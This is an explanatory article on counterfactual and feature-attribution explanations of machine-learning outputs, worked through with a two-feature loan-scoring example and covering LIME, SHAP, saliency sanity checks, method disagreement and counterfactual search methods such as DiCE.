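# Counterfactual explanations and the problem of evaluating explanation quality

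## What does it mean to explain one output of a model?

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have had to differ for a model to give a different output. For example, a bank that has refused a loan might tell the applicant how much higher their income would have had to be for approval. Counterfactual explanations are part of explainable artificial intelligence, whose researchers try to make the outputs of models understandable to the people who build them, work with them or are affected by their decisions. These researchers have many methods for producing explanations but little agreement on what makes one good. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that many papers called their models interpretable without explaining what they meant, and concluded that the word covers several separate ideas.

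### A small lender

A model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns an output. The description consists of features, which are measured properties of the case, such as a person's income or age. In machine learning, a computer works out the function from past examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Many models return a score, which is a single number, and whoever runs the system makes a decision by comparing the score with a threshold.

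Take a lender whose model has only two features: annual income in thousands, and the number of payments the applicant has missed in the past. The score is

z = 0.1 × income − missed payments − 4

and the lender approves the loan when z is at least 0. An applicant with an income of 45 and two missed payments gets 4.5 − 2 − 4 = −1.5, so the lender refuses. On a graph with income along one axis and missed payments along the other, the points where z is exactly 0 form a straight line. This is the decision boundary, with refusals on one side of it and approvals on the other. Someone with no missed payments reaches it at an income of 40, someone with one at 50, and someone with two at 60.

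Real lending models have more features but often the same structure. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, simulated a lender using loan records from Lending Club, a peer lending platform. Their model estimated each applicant's probability of default from twelve features, and the simulated lender refused anyone above 23%. That threshold can't be derived from the data. A lender charging a high interest rate might sensibly use the same model but accept riskier borrowers. Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore treat explaining a score and explaining a decision as separate tasks. If the small lender's applicant had earned 55 instead of 45, the score would have risen by one point, to −0.5, but the decision would not have changed.

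### One output or the whole model

The small lender's formula needs no further explanation, since anyone can work through it by hand. Lipton calls this transparency, which in its strictest form requires that a person could step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Large neural networks fall far short of that standard. For them, and for models whose owners keep the workings secret, researchers use post-hoc explanations, which account for a trained model's output after the fact, without changing the model. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model functions internally, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns how it behaved and why.

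People also explain their decisions post hoc. As Lipton points out, the process by which a person reaches a decision may well differ from the process by which they later explain it, yet listeners still find the explanation informative. But such explanations can also mislead. Lipton gives the example of admissions offices that attributed their choices to virtues such as leadership or originality, when these explanations often hid racial or gender discrimination. Developers who tune a model's explanations until users like them could likewise produce misleading explanations, deliberately or not.

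Post-hoc explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all possible inputs, while a local one describes a single output or a small neighbourhood around it. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare the simplified models that researchers offer as explanations to Newtonian physics, which works well for most everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Anyone using such an approximation has to know where it fails. Approximations involve a trade-off among simplicity, insight and the range of inputs covered, and local methods give up range.

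Suppose the lender in the loan example added a rule that waives missed payments for anyone earning more than 100. An accurate local explanation of the refusal at an income of 45 would not reveal this rule, so it would not help an auditor check whether the lender treats rich and poor alike. For this reason, Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that local explanations are not evidence that a model as a whole is trustworthy. Conversely, a feature that matters a great deal across all applicants may play no part in one particular case.

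An explanation of a model, whether local or global, is about the model, so it can be correct even when the model is badly wrong about the world. Lipton describes a model for predicting death from pneumonia that gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. Hospitals had been treating the patients with asthma more aggressively, and more of them survived. A correct explanation of such a patient's low score would include asthma, but a doctor who took this to mean that asthma protects against pneumonia and sent the patient home would make a dangerous mistake.

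### Feature attribution

The most common kind of local explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. LIME and Shapley values are the dominant methods in the literature.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains one output by fitting a simple model near the input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the steps for a text classifier. LIME makes thousands of variants of the document by deleting words at random and runs the original model on each. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, counting the variants closest to the original document most heavily and giving only a few words, perhaps ten, nonzero weights. Those weights are the explanation. Because the procedure needs only inputs and outputs, it works on any classifier. The paper applies it to a classifier that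 sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and got 94% of unseen posts right. The explanation of one output rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. On ordinary web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%.

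Lloyd Shapley devised Shapley values in 1953, in game theory, to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. According to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko brought them into machine learning in 2010, and they became widely used after Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the version known as SHAP. The calculation starts from the model's average output, which is the best guess about an applicant when nothing is known about them. It then reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. That change can depend on which features are already known, so a feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that split an output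 into a sum of contributions, only this one meets three conditions: the contributions add up exactly to the output; an absent feature gets zero; and if the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same whatever the other features are, its contribution does not fall. The number of feature combinations doubles with every feature added, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical, and software usually estimates the values from a sample.

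If the small lender's average applicant has an income of 55 and 0.5 missed payments, then z = 5.5 − 0.5 − 4 = 1. Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut for linear models with independent features: a feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average.

| Feature | Weight | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 0.1 | 45 | 55 | −1.0 |
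| Missed payments | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The contributions add up to −2.5, the difference between the applicant's score of −1.5 and the average score of 1. The order in which the features are revealed doesn't change their contributions here. Revealing income first takes the score from 1 to 0 and then to −1.5, and revealing missed payments first takes it from 1 to −0.5 and then to −1.5. Missed payments account for more of the shortfall than income does.

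### Counterfactual and contrastive explanations

A lender could also tell the refused applicant, "With an income of 60, you would have been approved." *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) did much to popularize this form of explanation. Its example is a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. The paper defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. The paper takes the idea of a "closest possible world" from philosophy, where it has long been used to analyze statements about what would have happened. Such an explanation describes how the decision depended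 on facts about the applicant without describing the model's internal logic, so a lender can give one without publishing its model.

A counterfactual explanation must be valid, meaning that the model must give the changed input the other output. Anyone who can run the model can check this with one query. An applicant with an income of 60 and two missed payments scores 6 − 2 − 4 = 0 and passes, so the explanation is valid. It would be invalid with an income of 55, because that applicant scores −0.5. There is usually more than one valid counterfactual. The applicant would also have passed with no missed payments, or with an income of 50 and one missed payment. Choosing among such alternatives requires some measure of how large each change is.

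Contrastive explanation is closely related to counterfactual explanation but has a different origin. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed work from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to one another, and found that they usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, though they often leave the alternative unstated. A contrastive explanation of a model's output gives the reason the model produced that output (the fact) rather than a different one (the foil).

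*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) observes that writers often conflate counterfactual and contrastive explanations. A counterfactual explanation concerns a change to the input, whereas a contrastive one concerns the difference between two outputs, such as two treatments a doctor is considering for the same patient. An explanation of why software recommended one treatment over the other can list the symptoms each addresses without changing anything about the patient. The distinction blurs when there are only two possible outputs. A refused loan applicant who asks "why?" is almost certainly asking why they weren't approved, and a counterfactual that leads to approval answers that question. If the lender could also refer doubtful cases to a loan officer, "why refused rather than approved?"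 and "why refused rather than referred?" would need separate answers.

### Two correct explanations that disagree

The refused applicant now has two explanations. The attribution ranks missed payments first, at −1.5 against −1.0, while the counterfactual changes only income. Both are correct. The attribution explains the difference between this applicant's score and the average score, and the counterfactual identifies a change that would have brought the applicant's score to the threshold.

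An attribution of this kind depends on who the other applicants are, whereas a counterfactual depends on the approval threshold. If the lender's average applicant earned 70 instead of 55, the contribution of income would be −2.5 and income would top the ranking, even though the applicant, the model and the counterfactual would be unchanged. If the lender instead lowered its threshold from 0 to −1, the attribution would stay the same, but the income needed for approval would drop from 60 to 50.

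The same disagreement appears with real data. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of explanation on three standard datasets about income and credit. On two of them, changing features outside an attribution's top three generated more counterfactuals than changing any of the top three. This may be partly because more features lie outside the top three than in it. Still, the result shows that a feature ranked highly in an attribution does not necessarily have to change to alter the model's output.

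Explanations of an output can be compared by their faithfulness, which is how accurately they represent what the model does. Some authors call this fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating it from how convincing people find an explanation, because either can occur without the other. They worry about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how the model reached it. An explanation that is faithful but unconvincing can be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and it learned to label animals by their backgrounds. A faithful explanation of its output has to point to the snow. Because snow is a poor reason to call an animal a wolf, a person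 who sees this explanation learns not to rely on the classifier.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something. But faithfulness doesn't help us choose between the two explanations in the loan example, because the attribution adds up exactly and the counterfactual is valid. The choice has to depend on what the applicant wants to use the explanation for. Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change to get a better one next time. Which of these can a counterfactual really do for the person who receives it? And how could anyone tell whether this or any other kind of explanation is good?

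## What does a contrast add to feature attribution?

Critics of feature attribution have shown that some methods give nearly the same result whatever the model has learned, and that different methods often disagree about the same output. They have also shown that an attribution can be useless for predicting what the model would do with a changed input, which is what a refused loan applicant most wants to know. Philosophers and psychologists have argued that people who ask for an explanation want to know why one thing happened rather than another.

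### Saliency maps and randomized networks

For an image classifier the features are pixels, and software usually displays the attribution as a saliency map, in which the most important pixels are the brightest. Many of these maps look convincing because they trace the object in the photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on the model. They replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random values, one layer at a time from the output back. Inception v3, a network that recognizes objects in photographs, took 17 steps to randomize completely. In a second test they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained new networks to memorize them. These networks' answers matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images but were no better than chance on new ones.

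A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests. Maps of the plain gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, did change this much. But Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were random. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

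Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the signs of the pixel scores were scrambled almost at once. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the picture shows through even when the gradients are noise, and someone judging the maps by eye could easily miss the change.

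Failing these tests is not conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on how the weights are randomized. Researchers still use the tests, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does for a newer type of image classifier. But passing them proves little, since a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass. A valid counterfactual can't ignore the model the way Guided Backpropagation did, because its validity depends on the model's output.

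### Methods that disagree about the same output

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same output, and 21 had seen the results disagree. They objected when methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but differences in the numbers didn't bother them, since nearly all thought that numbers from different methods weren't comparable. One recalled a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

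The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP (a way of estimating Shapley values), on four datasets. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top k features that two methods share. Stricter measures also require the same rank or the same sign. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words. For a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Feature agreement on COMPAS looked better, but any two methods had to share at least three of their top five features because the data have only seven.

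In an online study of how practitioners decide which explanation to believe, 25 participants, about half from industry, compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. They chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time when it disagreed with another method, but chose Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value, only 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the theory behind a method or how recent it was, and another third cited a better match with their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky when checking whether a model uses something unexpected, such as the snow behind a wolf. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

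Some of this disagreement is harmless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between methods is informative only when they share several settings, including the baseline, which is the reference input or set of inputs with which an attribution compares the case. Otherwise the methods calculate different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to match. In the loan example, the gradient for income is +0.1 because each extra thousand raises the score by 0.1. The Shapley value for income is −1.0 because the applicant earns less than average. Both values are correct, but Krishna and colleagues' measures would record a disagreement about sign.

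This defence leaves the choice of settings to the user. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of models that detect floods in radar images, examines how a single method's attributions change depending on how it alters the input. It also warns that methods can agree and all be wrong. This is a problem for *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. *GRANITE* (2026) instead traces disagreement to its sources, such as how each method fills in the features it hides, and looks for regions of the data where the methods agree despite these differences.

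Attributions can also differ because the models do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to models of different types that made the same predictions, and got different attributions. This need not be a fault in SHAP, since two models can reach the same output in different ways and a faithful explanation should reflect that. But it means an attribution is a poor guide to which facts about an applicant matter in general. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related theorem, with the proof checked by computer in Lean. When two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on either. If a lender's model uses both income and tax paid, for example, retraining it might switch which of the two is more important. No ranking that orders the two features can therefore be both faithful to each model and stable across retraining.

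### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether someone who sees only an attribution can work out how the model would respond to a changed input. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the features' contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own term.

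The theorem also requires the class of possible models to include ones that behave in each of the ways the user wants to tell apart near the input, and that are piecewise linear with only a few pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this requirement. Finally, some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

The small lender's score is a sum of separate terms, so these conditions determine the contribution of income. That contribution equals the income term at the applicant's income minus the average income term over the baseline. The average depends on how the model treats people very unlike the applicant. Suppose half of the lender's past applicants earn 35 and half earn 75, so the average income is still 55. The table shows the lender's actual income term, 0.1 × income, and two alternatives. Each is linear between the values shown.

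| Income term at an income of: | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 75 | Average over past applicants | Contribution at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual model | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 | −1.0 |
| Model A | 3.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 | −1.0 |
| Model B | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | +1.0 |

Income has the same contribution in the actual model and model A, but a small raise would increase the applicant's score under the actual model and reduce it under model A. Under model B, a small raise would have exactly the same effect as under the actual model, but income's contribution has the opposite sign. An applicant who knew only income's contribution could not tell whether earning a little more would help.

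Bilodeau and colleagues state this as a result about statistical tests. The user looks at the attribution and chooses between two hypotheses, such as "the score rises with income here" and "the score falls with income here". Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each calculated for the least favourable model. Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both. The theorem says that for any complete and linear method,

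specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

which is no better than the coin. The proof constructs two models that share an attribution but behave in the two ways the user is trying to tell apart, just as the actual model and model A do.

A theorem about the worst-case model might not matter for models trained on real data, so the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on the three image datasets.

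*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) plays down the theorem as the unsurprising result that a linear summary can't capture a complicated model. It proves that attribution can fail even on very simple functions when features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features together.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not apply to linear models. An applicant who knew that the small lender's model was linear could divide the contribution of −1.0 by the income difference of −10 and recover the weight of 0.1. Nor does the theorem apply to gradients, which correctly describe the effect of a small enough change. And a Shapley value still measures what it is defined to measure, which is a feature's share of the difference between this output and the average.

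Anyone can still run the model on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether any of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, affects the output. This check raises no false alarms and detects a real effect more than 90% of the time, provided the output can't change too abruptly.

A counterfactual explanation gives the result of one such run, so it is reliable for that input but doesn't show how the model scores the inputs between it and the original. Model A would approve the applicant at an income of 65, but if they took this as advice and reached only 50, their score would be lower than before.

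### Why this rather than that?

Van Fraassen (1980) proposed that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. On this view, a why-question has a topic (the thing that happened) and a contrast class (the topic and the alternatives the questioner has in mind). It also depends on what counts as relevant in the context. Two people can therefore use the same words to ask different questions.

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton considers why some causes explain an event and others don't. (A different Lipton wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*.) A spark and oxygen both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. Peter Lipton's difference condition requires a contrastive explanation, of why P happened rather than Q, to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's failing to happen. If one house burned down rather than the house next door,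 the spark is a good explanation because there was no spark next door, while oxygen is a poor one because both houses had it.

The philosopher David Lewis held that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. Since that history may go back indefinitely, a contrast helps by limiting the answer to the places where the actual history differs from the alternative. Lewis also gave the best-known account of counterfactual statements. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true when, among the possible worlds where A happens, C happens in the ones most like ours. Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual explanations use the same idea in reverse, starting from an outcome, such as approval, and looking for the nearest input that produces it.

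Psychologists came to similar conclusions about everyday explanation. Hilton (1991) discusses the question of why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan. The war between the two countries was necessary for the bombing, but it explains nothing if they were also at war in the alternative the questioner has in mind. Miller reviewed over 250 publications and found that people tend to ask for explanations when something surprises them. The foil is then whatever they had expected, so including it in the question shows which part of the event they don't understand.

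The experiments in Miller's review support parts of this account. In one, people watched balls collide and judged what would have happened without the collision, and eye-tracking showed them following the path a ball would have taken. This is evidence that people imagine alternatives when they judge causes, but it doesn't show that every why-question has a foil. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, argue that some don't. In their view, someone who is just curious about how something came about wants an unbroken account of its causes, while people ask contrastive questions when they had expected something else.

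### One applicant, two foils

Whether an answer is good can depend on the foil. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, and the answer is that she was hot. That answer works if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but not if it was turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain both actions equally well.

Suppose the small lender introduces a second kind of loan at a higher interest rate. It still approves anyone with a score of at least 0 for the ordinary loan. Anyone else can have the higher-rate loan if their score is at least −2 and they have missed no more than one payment. The applicant with an income of 45 and two missed payments has a score of −1.5, and the lender refuses both loans.

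This applicant was refused rather than approved at the ordinary rate because the score was 1.5 points too low, and an income of 60 would have made up the difference. The applicant was refused rather than approved at the higher rate only because of the second missed payment, since the score was high enough for that loan. Income doesn't explain this second contrast, because no level of income would get an applicant with two missed payments the higher-rate loan. The lender refuses such applicants if their income is below 60 and gives the others the ordinary-rate loan. The Shapley values of the score are the same for both contrasts, with missed payments at −1.5 and income at −1.0.

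The lender could answer the question about the higher rate with a contrastive explanation: "You missed two payments, and our higher-rate loan allows only one." It could instead give a counterfactual explanation: "With one missed payment, you would have been offered the higher-rate loan."

Miller points out that the word "counterfactual" has two uses. In theories of causation it refers to an imagined case in which the cause is absent, but some writers on contrastive questions use it for the foil. A counterfactual explanation involves both, since it imagines a different input that would produce a specified foil, whereas a contrastive explanation needs only the foil.

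### Deriving one kind of explanation from the other

Attributions and counterfactuals differ less than these arguments suggest, because researchers can partly derive each from the other. Mothilal and colleagues compute an attribution by generating several counterfactuals for the same input and finding the fraction in which each feature changes. The small lender's applicant would have got the ordinary loan with an income of 60, with no missed payments, or with an income of 50 and one missed payment. Income and missed payments each change in two of these three cases, so each scores 2/3.

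Mothilal and colleagues also use counterfactuals to test attributions. A feature is necessary for an output to the extent that changing it alone can produce a different output. It is sufficient to the extent that keeping it fixed prevents the output from changing, however the other features change. On German Credit, a dataset with 20 features about loan applicants, none of the top three features from LIME or SHAP scored above 50% for necessity, and many scored below 30%. The two features that mattered most by the counting method, in 98% of the cases tested, were the ones that LIME ranked 13th and 18th. Mothilal and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of explanation are complementary, because counterfactuals mainly show what is necessary and attributions mainly show what is sufficient.

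*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) computes Shapley values using a set of counterfactuals as the baseline instead of ordinary past applicants. If the baseline is the single counterfactual with an income of 60 and two missed payments, income gets a contribution of −1.5 and missed payments get 0, so the attribution and the counterfactual agree completely. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions on the counterfactuals, Shapley values and the counting method give equivalent results. Some of the apparent conflict between attributions and counterfactuals therefore comes from the choice of baseline.

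Defenders of attribution can also reply that counterfactuals, like attributions, depend on an arbitrary choice. A minimal counterfactual needs a distance, which sets how a change in income compares with a change in missed payments. A complete attribution needs a baseline, as *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves. If a model returns 1 for everyone, no feature affects the output, so every feature should get 0. But contributions of 0 can't add up to 1. They can add up only to the difference between the output and some reference output.

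For the ordinary loan, suppose the distance measure treats 20 thousand of income as equal to one missed payment. The nearest counterfactual is then an income of 60 thousand, at a distance of 15/20 = 0.75, while having no missed payments is at a distance of 2. If 4 thousand of income equals one missed payment instead, the income of 60 thousand is at a distance of 15/4 = 3.75, and having no missed payments becomes the nearest counterfactual.

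Methods for finding counterfactuals can disagree, just as attribution methods do. Mothilal and colleagues compared Wachter and colleagues' method with DiCE, which generates a varied set of counterfactuals. On the German Credit dataset, feature scores derived from Wachter and colleagues' method correlated less with those from DiCE than with those from LIME and SHAP.

However, changing the baseline alters the contributions themselves, while changing the distance only affects which valid counterfactual the lender reports.

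## How is a counterfactual explanation found?

The small lender's model has two features and a straight decision boundary, so its counterfactuals are easy to find by hand. Most models have far more features and a boundary that nobody can draw, so software has to search for an input that is close to the original but gets the other output. Many search methods adapt the one Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

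### A penalty and a distance

To train a neural network, software adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the known answers for the training examples. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead, until the output matches the one they want. If f is the model, x the original input and y′ the wanted output, they look for the changed input x′ that minimizes

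λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes any difference between the model's output and the wanted output, y′, and is zero when the two are equal. The second term is the distance between the changed input and the original. The weight λ sets how heavily the first term counts relative to the second. When λ is small, the total is lowest when the input barely changes, so the software solves the problem repeatedly with increasing values of λ until the output is close enough to y′.

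Suppose the small lender's software looks for an income that raises the refused applicant's score from −1.5 to 0. It keeps the two missed payments fixed and counts every 12 thousand of income as one unit of distance. With λ = 0.2, the best income is 45 thousand, which is the applicant's current income. It rises to 55.8 thousand with λ = 1, 59.6 thousand with λ = 10 and 59.96 thousand with λ = 100. The squared penalty becomes so weak near the target that the search never reaches 60 thousand, so the lender would have to round up to report a valid counterfactual.

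An optimizer that can train the model can usually run this search too. It may stop at an input that is better than nearby inputs but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting inputs and keep the best result.

One example is a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the LSAT, a law school entrance exam. For each student, the search looked for a nearby input with a prediction of 0, which is average. A student with a grade average of 3.1 and an LSAT score of 39 had a prediction of 0.17, and the counterfactual lowered the LSAT score to 34. A Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 28 had a prediction of −0.77. The counterfactual raised this student's LSAT score to 33.5 and changed the student's race to white, which shows that the network's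 predictions depended on race.

The network represented race as 0 or 1, but an unrestricted search returned meaningless values between and outside those numbers. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the result closer to the original input. The small lender can do the same with missed payments by finding the smallest rise in income needed for approval with two missed payments, with one, and with none.

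### Choosing a scale for each feature

Comparing these options means adding a change in income to a change in missed payments. The 2019 paper *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* points out that the scales of different features rarely correspond in any meaningful way.

An early version of Wachter and colleagues' paper shows what happens if the software ignores differences in scale between features. Using ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance on the raw numbers, the search changed one student's exam score from 36 to 38.2 and grade average from 3.9 to 1.2. Grade averages span only a few points and exam scores span dozens, so a large fall in grades counted as a small change. After the researchers divided each feature by its standard deviation, the counterfactual for the same student was an exam score of 32.3 and a grade average of 3.8.

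The final version of the paper instead divides the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adds up the results. To calculate the MAD of income, the lender finds the median income, works out how far each applicant's income is from it, and takes the median of those differences. For incomes of 30, 43, 55, 67 and 80, the median is 55 and the MAD is 12. If the top earner made 1,000 instead of 80, the MAD would still be 12, but the standard deviation would rise from about 18 to about 381. Dividing by the standard deviation would therefore let one very rich applicant make everyone else's changes in income look tiny.

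Adding up the changes also favours sparse counterfactuals, which change few features. Euclidean distance treats several small changes as smaller than one large change with the same total, so it tends to spread the change over many features. When the changes are added instead, the smallest total often comes from changing only the feature that moves the output most per unit of distance. Wachter and colleagues wanted sparse counterfactuals because people can understand them easily. For a network that predicted diabetes risk from eight features, typical counterfactuals changed only one or two, such as insulin level.

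The survey *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) notes that calculating the MAD requires the training data, which an outsider who can only query the model doesn't have. The MAD is also 0 for any feature on which more than half of the applicants have the same value, so it can't be used as a divisor there. Missed payments could easily be such a feature, so suppose the lender sets its scale to 1 by hand. The table gives the distances for two possible MADs of income.

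| Change | Result | Distance if income scale is 12 | Distance if income scale is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income +15 | Income 60, two missed payments | 1.25 | 1.88 |
| Income +5, one missed payment fewer | Income 50, one missed payment | 1.42 | 1.63 |
| Two missed payments fewer | Income 45, no missed payments | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The nearest counterfactual changes income alone when the income scale is 12 and both features when it is 8, although the two columns differ only in the spread of other people's incomes. In general, it changes income alone when the scale is above 10, both features when it is between 5 and 10, and missed payments alone when it is below 5. Setting the scale by a rule like the MAD stops the lender from picking whichever scale suits it, but the MAD measures how much incomes vary, which may have little to do with how hard it is for this applicant to earn more.

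### Several counterfactuals at once

If the choice among the three options is partly arbitrary, the lender could report more than one. Wachter and colleagues suggested keeping the different results from random starting points, but these are often nearly identical. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, designed DiCE to search for a whole set at once. It minimizes the average penalty for missing the wanted output, plus the average distance from the original, minus a reward for diversity.

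The reward is the determinant of a table of similarities. The similarity of two counterfactuals is 1/(1 + the distance between them), which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. For a set of two, the determinant is 1 minus the square of their similarity. With an income scale of 12, the counterfactuals "income 60, two missed payments" and "income 61, two missed payments" are 0.08 apart, and their determinant is 0.15. Replacing the second with "income 50, one missed payment" raises the determinant to 0.88. In a set of any size, the determinant is 0 if two members are identical, so DiCE can't raise the reward by adding duplicates.

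DiCE also has a different penalty for missing the wanted output. If a classifier returns a probability and the target is 1, a squared penalty keeps pushing the input after the decision has changed. DiCE's penalty drops to zero once the output clears the threshold by a fixed margin. As a last step, the software undoes small changes to the input wherever the counterfactual stays valid without them.

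On four datasets about income, credit and bail, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even in sets of ten. For sets of ten on the COMPAS data, the next best method, which used random starting points, produced mostly invalid or duplicate counterfactuals. But a varied set has to include some counterfactuals that are further from the original input. DiCE's search also follows gradients, so it only works on models whose output changes smoothly with their input.

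*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, a 2026 paper, describes another way to get variety: run several search methods and discard any counterfactual that is worse than another on at least one measure and better on none. With an income scale of 8, removing both missed payments changes one feature at a distance of 2.00. Raising income by 15 also changes one feature but at a distance of 1.88, so the lender can drop the first option. The mixed option changes two features but stays because it is the nearest. The applicant can then choose between changing one feature and changing two for a smaller total distance.

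### Proving that nothing is nearer

Unlike a gradient search, integer programming can prove that a counterfactual is the nearest one, if the model is simple enough to write as a list of linear constraints. A solver takes the constraints, some of which may require whole numbers, and returns the best solution with a proof that no other is better.

For the refused applicant, let a be the increase in income and b the number of missed payments removed. With an income scale of 8, the lender's problem is to minimize the distance a/8 + b, subject to 0.1a + b ≥ 1.5, where b is 0, 1 or 2. A solver first ignores the requirement that b be a whole number. Raising the score by one point adds 1.25 to the distance if done through income and 1 if done through missed payments, so the nearest solution removes 1.5 missed payments, at a distance of 1.5. No real counterfactual can be nearer. The solver then splits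 the problem into two cases. If b is at most 1, the best solution removes one missed payment and adds 5 to income, at a distance of 1.625. If b is 2, the distance is at least 2. The solver has therefore proved, without trying every income, that the nearest counterfactual is at a distance of 1.625.

Russell, one of Wachter's co-authors, used integer programming to find diverse counterfactuals for linear models. When Mothilal and colleagues compared Russell's method with DiCE on such models, it found at most four counterfactuals for any COMPAS defendant, while DiCE found as many as they asked for. On two of the datasets, DiCE's sets were also closer to the original inputs. The solver's proof still holds, because it covers the single problem the solver was given and the comparison scored whole sets.

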